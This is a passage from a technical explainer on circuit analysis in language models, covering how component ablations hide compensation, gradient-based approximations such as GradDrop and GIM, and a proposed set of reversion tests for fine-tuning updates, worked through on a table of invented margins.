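Removing more components can also do less damage. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75 logits, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads add 1.44 logits to the margin while the circuit is working, but lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, once the circuit is gone. A joint test can therefore understate a group's importance if it also removes components that would have reduced performance further.

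### Corrected gradients as a cheaper search

Ablating every component separately is expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates each effect by multiplying the change in a component's output by the gradient of the score:

$$\hat{I}(a) = (\tilde{a} - a)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of all components on a pair of prompts, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that the method can overlook a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose ablating a component removes 1 logit directly and later layers restore 0.9, for a true loss of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the repair by 10%, as 0.99, the estimated loss is only 0.01.

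Their correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Blocking the layer responsible for the repair reveals the component's full effect of 1 logit. Averaging the absolute estimates across layers then gives about 0.1 in a 12-layer model, which is enough to flag the component for a proper test. GradDrop helps less when one averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another.

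GradDrop is designed to predict the result of an ordinary ablation more accurately, so it does not correct for the compensation that an ordinary ablation hides. It is the method that reached 0.665 in the search for backup heads. When Gong and colleagues ran it with and without the name movers and subtracted the results, it reached 0.938, almost the same as conditional co-ablation. Comparing the two conditions evidently matters much more than whether one uses gradients or ablations.

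Kramár and colleagues also check for components that the estimates miss. They patch random subsets of the remaining components and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. This gives a statistical upper limit on the missed effects, but the limit depends on effects roughly adding up, which is doubtful where components compensate for one another.

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head, as Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. A head's attention weights always add up to 1. Suppose it gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values of 1, 1 and 0, so that its output is 1. If we suppress attention to the first position, the second receives all the weight and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we suppress both, because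 the third position then receives all the weight and the output falls to 0.

Gradients miss this for the same reason. If $s_j$ is the weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is how much the final score would rise with more weight there, the gradient with respect to that position's attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

When all the positions that receive attention carry the same information, the gradient is zero because it depends on differences between them. A gradient-based test then misses the importance of the query and key weights that direct the attention.

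GIM makes three changes to the backward pass. It spreads the attention weights more evenly, which brings in positions with different information. It holds the normalization factors fixed. It also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, because the usual calculation counts that input twice.

On a benchmark that compares the performance of selected circuits with that of the full model, GIM averaged 2.13 and the best earlier gradient method averaged 1.56. A score above 1 means the circuit outperforms the full model, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the circuit represents the model more accurately. The two methods scored about the same on a second measure, which tests how closely the circuits match the model. Edin and colleagues also tested GIM's three changes by removing them one at a time. Removing the more even attention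 weights usually made little difference, while removing either of the others often made a large one.

GIM also assumes that an intervention affects all the interacting attention scores together. Reverting a query matrix changes all of a head's scores at once, so the assumption may suit query and key updates better than single ablations, but this has not been shown.

### A procedure for fine-tuning updates

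These tests can be combined to examine a fine-tuned model. The last column of the table separates what researchers have tried on weight updates from what is inferred from ablations.

| Test | What to run | What it can show | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion and retention | Revert each group alone, then retain each group alone | How strongly a group interacts with all the other updates | Weight updates in image classifiers |
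| Joint reversion | Revert two or more groups and compare the cost with the sum of their separate costs | Which groups can substitute for each other | Mostly ablations |
| Conditional reversion | Revert a group with and without the main group in place | Groups that matter only once another is gone | Ablations only |
| Freezing | Revert a group and replay later outputs from the fine-tuned model | Whether later components respond or already supplied the same thing | Ablations only |
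| Matched random sets | Repeat the tests on random sets of updates | Whether the result depends on which weights one chose | Weight updates, for retention only |

Suppose we divide the updates into four groups: query-key (Q), value-output (V), MLP (M), and everything else, such as normalization layers and biases (N). We can keep or revert each group, so there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations. Reverting all four groups gives the pretrained model, and keeping all four gives the fine-tuned model. Of the other fourteen combinations, four keep one group, six keep two and four keep three. We can build these fourteen without further training. The table gives invented margins for all sixteen.

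| Other updates kept | Margin with N reverted | Margin with N kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Q | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| V | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| M | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Q and V | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Q and M | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| V and M | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Q, V and M | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Fine-tuning raises the margin by 5.5, from −2.0 to 3.5. Reverting Q, V or M alone does not lower it, while reverting N alone lowers it by 0.5. Single reversions would therefore rank N first, although N accounts for less than a tenth of the improvement. Retaining only one update at a time corrects much of this error, since M alone raises the margin by 5 and V alone raises it by 3. Reverting V and M together lowers the margin by 5, which confirms that they can substitute for each other.

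Q looks irrelevant in both single tests, because reverting it alone doesn't lower the margin and retaining it alone doesn't raise it. But when M is already reverted, reverting Q as well lowers the margin from 3.5 to 1.5. Q improves the route that V uses, which affects the margin only when M isn't there to compensate. Only a joint or conditional test can detect a group like Q.

The result also depends on what we revert first. If we revert both V and M, the test of Q again shows no effect, because the route Q improves is already gone. The extra damage from reverting Q and M together is 2, and the three-way interaction term for Q, V and M is −2, so the two cancel. Smaller primary sets are therefore worth testing as well as the full one.

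Freezing would then show why reverting M leaves the margin at 3.5. We revert M, hold the heads with V's updates at their recorded outputs from the fine-tuned model, and measure again. If the margin falls, those heads were responding to the reversion. If it stays at 3.5, they were probably already supplying enough to maintain it. The MLPs with reverted weights must stay unfrozen, since replaying their fine-tuned outputs would undo the reversion. A weight edit acts at every token position, so the recording has to cover all of them. Both models should also run on the same fixed text, because the recorded outputs no longer line up once the edited model generates a different word.

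These tests need a continuous metric, such as the margin or the right answer's logit. In the table, every combination with V or M has a positive margin, so accuracy would show that these groups are substitutes but would not reveal Q's effect at all. Measuring an interaction also takes more test questions than measuring the effect of a single ablation. Each pairwise interaction combines four measured scores, so if each score has an independent error of 0.1, the interaction has an error of 0.2. Using the same questions for every combination usually reduces this error.

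Random comparison sets should match the tested group in the number of weights in each layer, as Liao and colleagues' sets did, and preferably in the size of the changes. For joint tests, it would also help to choose sets that do about as much damage as V when reverted alone, by analogy with the 16 matched sets of heads. If reverting M together with such a set does as much extra damage as reverting M together with V, there is no reason to think V is a special substitute for M.

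The number of combinations doubles with every added group, so ten groups give 1,024. Reverting each group alone, retaining each alone and reverting every pair takes only 65 edited models. Conditional tests can then follow up any pair whose joint reversion has a different effect from the sum of the two single reversions. In the example, this smaller set of tests would show that V and Q each interact with M. The set includes retentions because single and pairwise reversions would miss three groups that can each produce the full effect alone, since reverting any two leaves the third.
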